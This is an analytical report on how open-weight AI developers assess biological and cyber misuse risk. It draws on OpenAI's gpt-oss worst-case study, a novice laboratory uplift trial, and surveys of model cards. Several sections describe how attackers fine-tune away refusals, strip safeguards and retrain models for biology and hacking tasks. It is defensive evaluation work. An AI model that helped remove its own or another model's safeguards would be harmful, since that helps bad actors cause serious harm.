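# How smaller and open-weight AI developers assess biological and cyber risk

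## Which developers lack biosecurity and security specialists, and what must they assess?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from much of the published work on biology and computer security. That knowledge helps students, doctors and network administrators, but it could also help someone grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers, so several large AI companies test their models for such uses before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 multiple companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

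Testing of this kind should end in a domain risk assessment, which is a judgment of how far a model could help cause serious harm in one field. This requires domain specialists, people trained in biosecurity, weapons-relevant science or offensive security (attacking computer systems) who can design the tests and interpret the results. Not every organisation that can train a capable model employs such people. In this report, a smaller developer is one with few or no domain specialists on its staff, even if it has very large models and a great deal of money.

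### From a test score to a judgment

Suppose a museum worries that chatbots will help amateurs pick the locks on its display cases. Before testing, it needs a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm, what steps they would have to complete, and where they would normally fail. The museum settles on a beginner with picks from an online shop and ten minutes alone in the gallery. He has to identify the lock, choose the right tool, open the lock by feel and leave without meeting a guard.

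A capability evaluation measures what the chatbot can do at its best. The museum might ask it 100 written questions about locks. Or it might recruit two groups of beginners, give one group the chatbot and the other only a search engine, and time how long each takes to open a practice lock. A safeguards test measures whether the chatbot refuses when a user says he wants to open a museum case. The two results can differ completely, because a chatbot that can answer as well as a locksmith may refuse every such request, and another may answer every request incorrectly.

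Suppose the chatbot answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly. A locksmith might tell the museum that this score is harmless, because beginners fail at the feel of the pins, which no written answer can teach. Or she might notice that the chatbot can work out from a photograph what a beginner is doing wrong, and worry even at a score of 60. She would also ask about marginal risk, the risk that the chatbot adds to what lock-picking videos and library books already allow. Anyone can download a set of questions, but it is much harder to find someone who can interpret the score as the locksmith does.

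Developers differ in how much they rely on quantitative benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the documents in which companies state how they will handle dangerous capabilities. It notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A numerical threshold is attractive to a company without specialists because any engineer can check whether a model has crossed it. But deciding which score on which benchmark indicates danger requires a threat model and a person competent to write one.

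### Staffing and openness

A developer's task depends on whether it has specialists and whether it gives away its models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum of access that runs from models no outsider can use, to models available through an app or programming interface, to models with downloadable weights, and finally to models whose training data and code are public as well. Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by an organisation that campaigns for open source, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

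Making a model's weights downloadable is the step that matters for misuse, because licence terms do little after that. The French company Mistral, for instance, attaches a revenue restriction to its Medium 3.5 model, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Such a clause binds commercial customers but does not hinder someone planning a crime.

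It is easy to see which developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi (a phone and car maker) do so for their GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and MiMo models respectively. So do Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that also releases the training data and code for its Olmo models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford analysis listing more than a dozen Chinese organisations with high-performing open models, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. OpenAI and Meta also release open-weight models, and have far more resources to assess them than a non-profit like Ai2.

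Staffing is much harder to observe. The closest thing to a comparative measure is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It grades what companies do and disclose, but does not count the biologists they employ. For risk assessment, it gives OpenAI a C+, Meta a D+, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F each. Seven experts assigned the grades using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

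Any ranking of these developers by specialist staff is therefore provisional. OpenAI is classed as well staffed because of its published work, including a study in which it adversarially retrained its own open-weight gpt-oss models to see how dangerous they could become. Meta is classed the same way more because a company of its size can afford to hire specialists. Alibaba and Xiaomi can afford them too, so a shortage of money would be a poor explanation if either lacks them. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral are younger and focus more narrowly on their models, and Ai2 has a non-profit's budget. This makes it more plausible that they have few specialists but does not establish it. Better evidence would be a biosecurity team on a company's website, a job advertisement for a specialist in offensive security, or authors with such backgrounds on a model card, the document a developer publishes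 to describe a model. An F from the Future of Life Institute is weaker evidence that a company lacks specialists, because the company may employ them without publishing their work.

### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone who holds the weights can alter them. According to Bengio and colleagues, malicious users usually do this by training the model further on harmful material (fine-tuning), deleting code that blocks harmful uses, or undoing the training that produced refusals. They acknowledge that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but they are concerned about the few who are highly motivated.

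A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can count refusals, filters and account bans towards its estimate of risk, because users reach the model only through them. An open-weight developer can't, because people who download the model can run it without these safeguards. From a good result on a safeguards test, the developer learns how the model will treat ordinary users, but very little about what an attacker could do with it. The developer therefore has to base most of its judgment on the capability evaluation. It also needs a tampered-model evaluation, which tests the model after someone has removed its safeguards or retrained it for harmful tasks.

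Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete its page, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies survive on private disks and other hosts. The operator of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Attackers have good reason to keep the old version, and products built on it inherit its flaws.

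An open-weight developer's assessment has to hold for a long time, because attackers will be able to combine the weights with fine-tuning methods and supporting software that did not exist at release. The developer can test again a year later, but the result can guide only its next model. It should therefore take any precautions before publication. Bengio and colleagues mention giving outside auditors full access before release and releasing the model in stages to progressively larger groups.

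None of this shows that open release is generally a mistake. Open weights let outside researchers look for flaws, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and give institutions that could never afford to train a large model something to build on. Bengio and colleagues allow that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. But someone has to establish that a given model is that harmless, and doing so is itself a domain risk assessment.

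Developers can also appeal to marginal risk and argue that a new model adds little to what people can already download. This is fair for a single release, but it becomes misleading when repeated because small increases accumulate. If each release raised the total risk by 5 per cent, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor, but after ten releases the total would be 63 per cent higher.

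### How widely people use open-weight models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. By March 2026 they counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads across American, Chinese and European developers, six times the figure of a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. (The paper elsewhere puts the total for its tracked models at over 3 billion and does not reconcile the two figures.)

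| Developer | Risk-assessment grade, Future of Life Institute | A measure of use, from Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | 79.0 million downloads, July 2025 to March 2026 |
| Meta | D+ | 476.0 million Llama downloads by March 2026 |
| Alibaba | F | 942.1 million Qwen downloads by March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | F | 128.2 million downloads by January 2026 |
| Mistral | F | 124.3 million downloads by January 2026 |
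| Z.ai | F | 7.9 million downloads of one GLM-5 version by May 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Not graded | 11.7 million downloads of Kimi K2.5 by May 2026 |
| Ai2 | Not graded | 14.8 million downloads, August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not graded | 27.2 per cent of open-model text on OpenRouter, January 2026 |

Download counts are a crude measure of how much a model is used. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, but that figure is not comparable with Lambert and Brand's because the counting rules differ.

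Download totals exaggerate the spread of the models that a biosecurity specialist would most want to examine, so model size matters more for questions of serious harm. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on modest hardware and are generally much weaker than the leading systems. DeepSeek alone accounted for 47 per cent of downloads in the largest class, above 250 billion parameters.

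Traffic data capture the larger models better. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many competing models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models, by volume of text, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's data cover only its own traffic, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch models, but they show that a new model can come into heavy use there quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model was handling more than a quarter of the open-model text that Lambert and Brand could observe there. An outside tester who began work on release day would have had a few weeks before the model was in heavy use.

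People also make many modified versions of these models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Most are presumably harmless adaptations to a language or a trade, but an assessment of the original model does not automatically cover any of them.

According to the same account, leading open models are two to five months behind closed models with similar scores on a general ranking. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of task that models can complete, is about 4.4 months. On those figures, an open-weight developer may soon face the question about novices and biological weapons that closed developers faced in 2025, but without the safeguards those developers relied on. General scores are not enough to determine whether it does. On a test of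 scientific work, 凤凰网 reports, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent against 63 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the open models scored below 10 per cent. Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models, so the comparison favours OpenAI. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that open models lag by the same few months in biology as in general ability.

### Where an assessment can come from

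A developer without specialists can turn to several outside sources for help. Governments run testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, develops shared safety practices. Contractors sell evaluations. Public benchmarks cost little to run, though the developer must interpret its own score. Independent researchers and government institutes also sometimes run uncommissioned tests, which the developer neither requested nor paid for. For example, NIST says CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in response to a White House plan that directed CAISI to study Chinese systems. In a later evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 weaker on some benchmarks that the company had left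 out of its own report, including one for cybersecurity. Some models may be released without anyone having assessed their biological or cyber risk.

When a model card contains no such assessment, the reader cannot tell why. The developer may have had nobody able to do the work, in which case access to outside specialists would help, or it may have had the people and decided against it. Staff and money do not guarantee caution. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those commitments concern what a company does after a bad result, so weakening them is evidence about its willingness to act rather than its capacity to assess risk.

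The developer may also have done the assessment and kept it private. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cites one unnamed person who said the company had run such evaluations internally, and adds that Chinese companies do not announce such details. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* notes that the scope and timing remain unknown. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but if the source is right, DeepSeek's F for risk assessment at least partly reflects a failure to publish. Graders who work from public documents and survey answers could not have distinguished an unpublished assessment from a missing one.

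## What does an adequate assessment of an open-weight model require?

OpenAI has published the fullest account of how a company assessed an open-weight model before release. It released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as it could. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) adds results for the released version and lists what outside reviewers asked for. The account is detailed enough to show what each step requires, although parts of it are open to criticism and there is no agreement that it sets the minimum a developer should do.

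### The attacker and the threshold

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the level called High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues worried more about advanced attackers who would use AI to work at a larger scale.

Because anyone can alter open weights, OpenAI also had to consider what an adversary could do with them. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training software, the ability to gather specialist data and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a great deal of further training on the finished model. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours training the larger gpt-oss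 model, or about 240 years on a single chip.

Someone who can retrain the model is hardly a novice, so in biology the threat model involves two people, one who retrains the model and one who uses it. It also leaves out actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, notes that OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such actors.

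Writing a threat model takes almost no computing, but it requires a biologist and a security specialist. A smaller developer could borrow OpenAI's, which is public, but would still need someone to notice where it does not fit. For instance, gpt-oss handles only text, which OpenAI considered a limit on the model's usefulness in laboratory work that depends on visual information. A developer whose model can read photographs could not assume the same limit.

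### Testing the model as released

OpenAI first tested the version of gpt-oss-120b that ordinary users would get. It responded safely to about 98 per cent of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) about violence and non-violent crime. It scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further to remove its refusals. Afterwards it refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. The original score of zero had therefore measured only the safeguards. A developer that published that score as evidence that the model was harmless would mislead readers, perhaps unknowingly.

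Neither step requires a biologist. Any team that can train a competitive model can probably also train the refusals out of it, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A developer therefore can't easily justify testing only the released version by saying it lacks specialists.

### Retraining for biology

An evaluation of a tampered model can do more than remove refusals. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to search the web and to do better at biology, using public question sets, synthetic exercises and OpenAI's own data. Some of that data came from work with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with national security experience involving dangerous pathogens.

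The retrained model did very well on written knowledge, passing the approximate expert score of 20 per cent on the long questions it had previously refused. It did worse at troubleshooting experiments. On ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting of published laboratory procedures, OpenAI reports that every model it tried scored below both the median expert (42 per cent) and the experts' consensus score (54 per cent). Every model also scored below the expert mark of 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, a new test built from procedures that are not available online.

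Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on the choice of expert baseline. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, all the models beat the 63 per cent baseline for a strong individual expert, but none beat the 80 per cent baseline, which OpenAI calculated from the experts' most common answers. A domain specialist should choose between the two baselines.

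Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other in-house biology tests. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, ran four tests of its own, and the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 on them. SecureBio also questioned the model by hand and gave it longer design tasks, and judged it shallower and less reliable than o3.

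This part of the study relied heavily on specialists. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience take ProtocolQA to establish the human scores, and 12 take TroubleshootingBench. Scientists, possibly including some of the same ones, also wrote out procedures they had used, and OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100. Keeping questions private matters because a public test may have been in a model's training data. A developer without specialists could run public biology tests but could not produce this material alone.

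### Retraining for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles solved by breaking into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The retrained model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored three points lower than o3. None of the other techniques they tried added more than four points.

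They also used five cyber ranges, emulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps. Without help, every model scored zero. Most of the failures they saw came from poor time management, poor tool use or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security.

Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Someone hunting for flaws in public code on his own machine might not mind making that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably would.

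A smaller developer with good engineers could repeat much of this work, since the puzzles come from public competitions. It would need a security specialist to build the cyber ranges and to grade the puzzles by difficulty, as OpenAI's in-house expert did. Wallace and colleagues treat a low score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached High.

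### The case for release, and what reviewers changed

OpenAI also asked how much risk gpt-oss would add beyond that of the open models people could already download. It first compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, which scored roughly three to five points lower on SecureBio's tests. Over a few weeks during the study, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. The marginal risk then looked smaller, because OpenAI found that at least one open model now scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of its biology tests.

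Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models can do. For marginal risk, this errs on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. It is less reassuring about absolute risk, because attackers could already get more out of the rival models than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

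The case for release therefore depended on two claims: that retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, which was below High, and that comparable open models already existed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

The weak point is o3, which, according to METR, had already beaten the expert mark on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The assessment therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which has about a hundred questions.

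METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has published on AI agents that exploit software flaws, reviewed the method for OpenAI before release. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations and acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on troubleshooting, updated an old virology test, explained its expert scores and separated refusals from genuine failures. It also added TroubleshootingBench, which was probably the most valuable change because it gave OpenAI a second test on which o3 fell short of experts. OpenAI rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, saying that nothing else gave the same signal.

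OpenAI would consider only recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says that its conclusions did not change.

METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High but did not get them. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether o3 belonged below High, even if they can see whether gpt-oss scored below o3.

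In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, accepted that gpt-oss was not much more useful for biological misuse than other open models. He praised the use of outside experts, but he did not think the tests ruled out High. He guessed that there was perhaps a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and a 35 per cent chance that o3 would. He still tentatively supported the release. A commenter on his post thought the model posed next to no risk because its developers had tuned it to score well on benchmarks and it hallucinated constantly, a disagreement that more benchmark scores would not settle.

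### What a laboratory trial adds

OpenAI defined High in biology by what a novice can achieve with a model's help, but all its tests examined the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters.

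In the summer of 2025, the participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions on harmless stand-ins for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no procedures, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five with the internet only (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports the results for each task. The group with language models succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55)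 and producing the virus (18 against 12), and slightly less often at assembling DNA (16 against 18).

The models may still have been useful. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, the models probably helped a little but are unlikely to have had an enormous effect.

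Unlike a question set, the trial shows what novices do with a model's answers in practice. In a METR (2026) post, a researcher who helped run the trial recalls that o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices with o3 still lacked hands-on skill and mostly failed. When they asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong materials, errors a beginner is unlikely to notice. They ordered materials sooner than the other group but were right about equally often. Four in ten never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

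The trial is also relevant to gpt-oss, although Hong and colleagues did not test it. If retrained gpt-oss was roughly as good at biology as o3, and a group with access to o3 and the strongest other models of the time gained only modestly, then gpt-oss would probably have given similar novices modest help too. I trust this inference more than a comparison of question scores, but it became possible only six months after OpenAI had published the weights.

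The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in August 2025. Later models may make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and people may now be better at using models. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether models help someone obtain materials or set up a workspace. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. A larger effect in a repeat trial would matter because forecasters would associate a fivefold benefit with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

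Such evidence is slow to produce. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Creating a question set can cost more or less than that. METR gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, and estimates $0.4 million for a leading virology test. But a developer can run an existing question set on a new model within days, whereas a new trial requires more weeks of laboratory work.

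METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between, but only for releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open weights. Trials of closed models, which reach a given level of ability first, may be too slow for open-weight developers to rely on. Open models trail closed ones by two to five months on general scores, and the Hong trial was published nearly eight months after its first session. Unless the lag in biology is much longer, open models would catch up with the tested ones before the results were published.

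### Does this standard fit only a company like OpenAI?

OpenAI does not break down its study's costs, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the people and materials each step needs.

| Step | What it takes | Could a developer without specialists do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Specialists in both fields, hardly any computing | No, but it could start from a published one |
| Tests of the released model | Engineers, some computing, question sets | Yes, as far as obtaining scores |
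| Removing refusals | Engineers, computing for further training | Yes |
| Retraining for biology | The same, plus data from biologists | Partly, with public data |
| Private biology tests | Unpublished questions, scientists to write them and set expert scores | No |
| Retraining and tests for cybersecurity | Practice puzzles, emulated networks, a security specialist | Partly, with public puzzles |
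| Comparison with other open models | Computing and the same tests | Yes, if it has the tests |
| Outside review | Independent specialists, and weeks to act on their advice | No |
| Release decision | Managers, with specialists to interpret the results | Only with advice |
| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million, four staff for over a year, 153 participants | No |

A small non-profit could fairly object that this kind of assessment depends on OpenAI's resources. Wallace and colleagues used the company's best internal training methods, its private data and a version of o3 without refusals, which outsiders cannot get. Even they lacked the capacity to retrain every rival model for comparison. A small developer also cannot easily simulate an attacker who is better equipped than itself.

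The objection is right about the whole package, but the study suggests that a developer would have come fairly close to OpenAI's result with just two of the less demanding steps, removing refusals and adding web browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to those steps, and their cybersecurity training achieved very little. This evidence comes from one model, which had already had intensive training before the study began. A less intensively trained model might have more room to improve, so a developer should be wary of assuming that the two steps would be enough for its own.

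Several of the expensive steps produce material that more than one developer can use. Once scientists have taken a test, developers can reuse their scores when assessing later models. An organisation like SecureBio can keep its questions private and run them for many clients. The Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders paid for the Hong trial, and staff from six AI companies helped design and run it. METR's post suggests that companies could pool money for more trials, or that government institutes could run them. Its author thinks good staff are harder to find than funding.

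A developer must do some of the work itself, however much others help. It has to give outside testers the model before release, preferably with the refusals already removed, and leave enough time to act on the results. It also has to decide which results count as a pass. A smaller developer can copy most of OpenAI's tests in outline, but not the thresholds for the High capability level, because OpenAI has not published them.

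## What do these developers publish about biological and cyber risk?

To judge how much an open-weight model could help with a biological or cyber attack, outsiders depend mostly on what its developer has published, which is usually little. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluation practices behind 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the American research institute RAND. They argue that developers designed most current practices for closed models, so these miss risks that come with downloadable weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open models. Only one of the 37 families fulfilled approaches PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

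This count suggests that the documents for a typical open-weight model contain little evidence that takes into account that anyone can alter it. The other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous. Some may have gone through the ordinary tests that closed models get, and a weak model can be harmless even if nobody has evaluated it properly.

### What model cards contain

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found model cards for 498. The documentation for 376 included fields specifically about safety, though developers often buried the information in a general description file.

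Chae and colleagues then searched the cards for words associated with particular risks, using categories from a NIST framework. Information security came up most often, in the cards for 288 models. The cards for 256 models contained at least one word related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) topics.

A keyword search finds matches in the model cards of about half of the popular open models, but a match doesn't show that the developer tested the model for weapons risk. The search would count a card with the line "Do not use this model to develop biological weapons". It would also count a card reporting that the model, with its refusals removed, answered 22 per cent of a set of unpublished virology questions correctly, against 30 per cent for practising virologists. A biologist could learn something about the model only from the second card. The search would even count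 a card whose author admitted that nobody had tested for biological misuse. The problem may be worse in cybersecurity, because a word about information security can refer to protecting users' data rather than attacking other people's computers.

Chae and colleagues similarly complain that many of the safety sections they examined contain only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone tested the model, what failures they saw or under what conditions its safety breaks down. The figure of 256 is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the number of cards that report a CBRN test. The true number could be far lower, and the number reporting a biology test lower still.

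The 500 models also do not represent 500 separate decisions, since 96 of them (19.2 per cent) are Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba added a sentence on biological weapons to its standard card, the count could rise by dozens without anyone having run a test. RAND's review avoids this problem by counting model families.

The wording of a model card depends largely on which developer wrote it. Chae and colleagues found more safety keywords in Meta's and Google's cards than in Qwen's. In their regressions, a model's download count explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented models.

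Chae and colleagues conclude that demand does not drive the documentation, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will push developers towards better disclosure. However, they measured depth by counting words, so a long list of prohibited uses could outscore a short report of a good experiment. They also studied only the top 500 models, all of them popular, and a comparison with obscure models might have shown a stronger relationship.

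Of the 500 models, 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy stating what users may not do. Alibaba has written such a policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache licence, whose broad grant of rights conflicts with restrictions on use. Even a clear and enforceable policy would not replace an assessment, because a developer can prohibit biological misuse without knowing whether the model could help with it.

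Cards also tend to leave out how other models shaped the one they describe. A developer may train its model on text produced by another company's model, or use another model to judge its answers. Chae and colleagues point out that downstream users then can't tell whether the model's refusals came from its own developer or from an upstream source. This also makes it harder for anyone assessing biological or cyber risk to decide whether tests of an earlier model still apply. They propose a template for a separate "safety card" that covers a model's ancestry, the sources of its safety training and the results of safety evaluations that others could use.

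### What technical reports contain

Technical reports have room for more detail than model cards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines both for ten widely used models. Each is the most-downloaded model from one of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released general-purpose models that year. For each model, the paper records how much information its documents contain about five kinds of safety work that matter especially for open weights. The table below covers two of them, the selection of training data for safety and the tampered-model evaluation.

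| Model | Developer | Selecting training data for safety | Tampered-model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
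| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Casper and colleagues found no mention of the other three kinds of work for any of the ten models. These were training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and building in ways to trace its copies and the models derived from it.

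They stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and that they did not intend the table as a scorecard. It measures the length of a passage, not its quality. A developer could have tested its model on ordinary biology or cyber questions, published the scores and still have "no mention" in the last column, because the table does not track such tests.

Even so, a shortage of specialists does not easily explain the last column. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM have the same entry there as Z.ai and DeepSeek. Casper and colleagues list Google among the companies that had reported their closed models approaching critical risk thresholds, so Google evidently had people who could assess those risks. More likely, it chose not to run a tampered-model evaluation on Gemma 3, or ran one and did not publish it. The gpt-oss study showed that removing a model's refusals takes engineers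 and some computing power, which all these companies have.

Several of the models in the table are small, and a large company might reasonably decide that a weak model does not need an elaborate attack simulation. It could explain this in a sentence or two, with a supporting score, so that readers would know it had considered the question. Most of these documents do not show that anyone did.

### How much a mention of data filtering tells a reader

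Six of the ten developers published at least a sentence about training data, more than for any other topic. Training data matters for biological risk because a model that never learned from dangerous documents is harder to make dangerous. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes joint research with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the University of Oxford. In that research, removing harmful data before training made a model over ten times better at resisting harmful retraining than adding defences afterwards did.

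Filtering training data may be within a smaller developer's budget. Casper and colleagues cite one method that used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

But filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues note that it reduced knowledge of biological risk in some experiments, while Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Success seems to depend on details that model cards often omit, such as how much data the developer removed. Some of the passages Casper and colleagues counted described safety work at a later stage of training rather than anything done to the original training data.

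Filtering also leaves a gap that an attacker with web access can exploit. In one experiment Casper and colleagues describe, a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer. Three sentences about removing harmful documents, as a reader might find for Qwen3 or Gemma 3, are therefore evidence that the developer took some care, but very weak evidence of what the finished model can do. To show what it can do, the developer would have to run a biology test on the filtered model, preferably with a search tool, and publish the result.

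### The current generation of models

Casper and colleagues read 2025 documents for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and all three developers have since released newer models. Their table omits Moonshot, Xiaomi and Mistral. The "no mention" entry for GLM-4.5 may not apply to GLM-5, and the documents for Moonshot's Kimi may differ from DeepSeek's.

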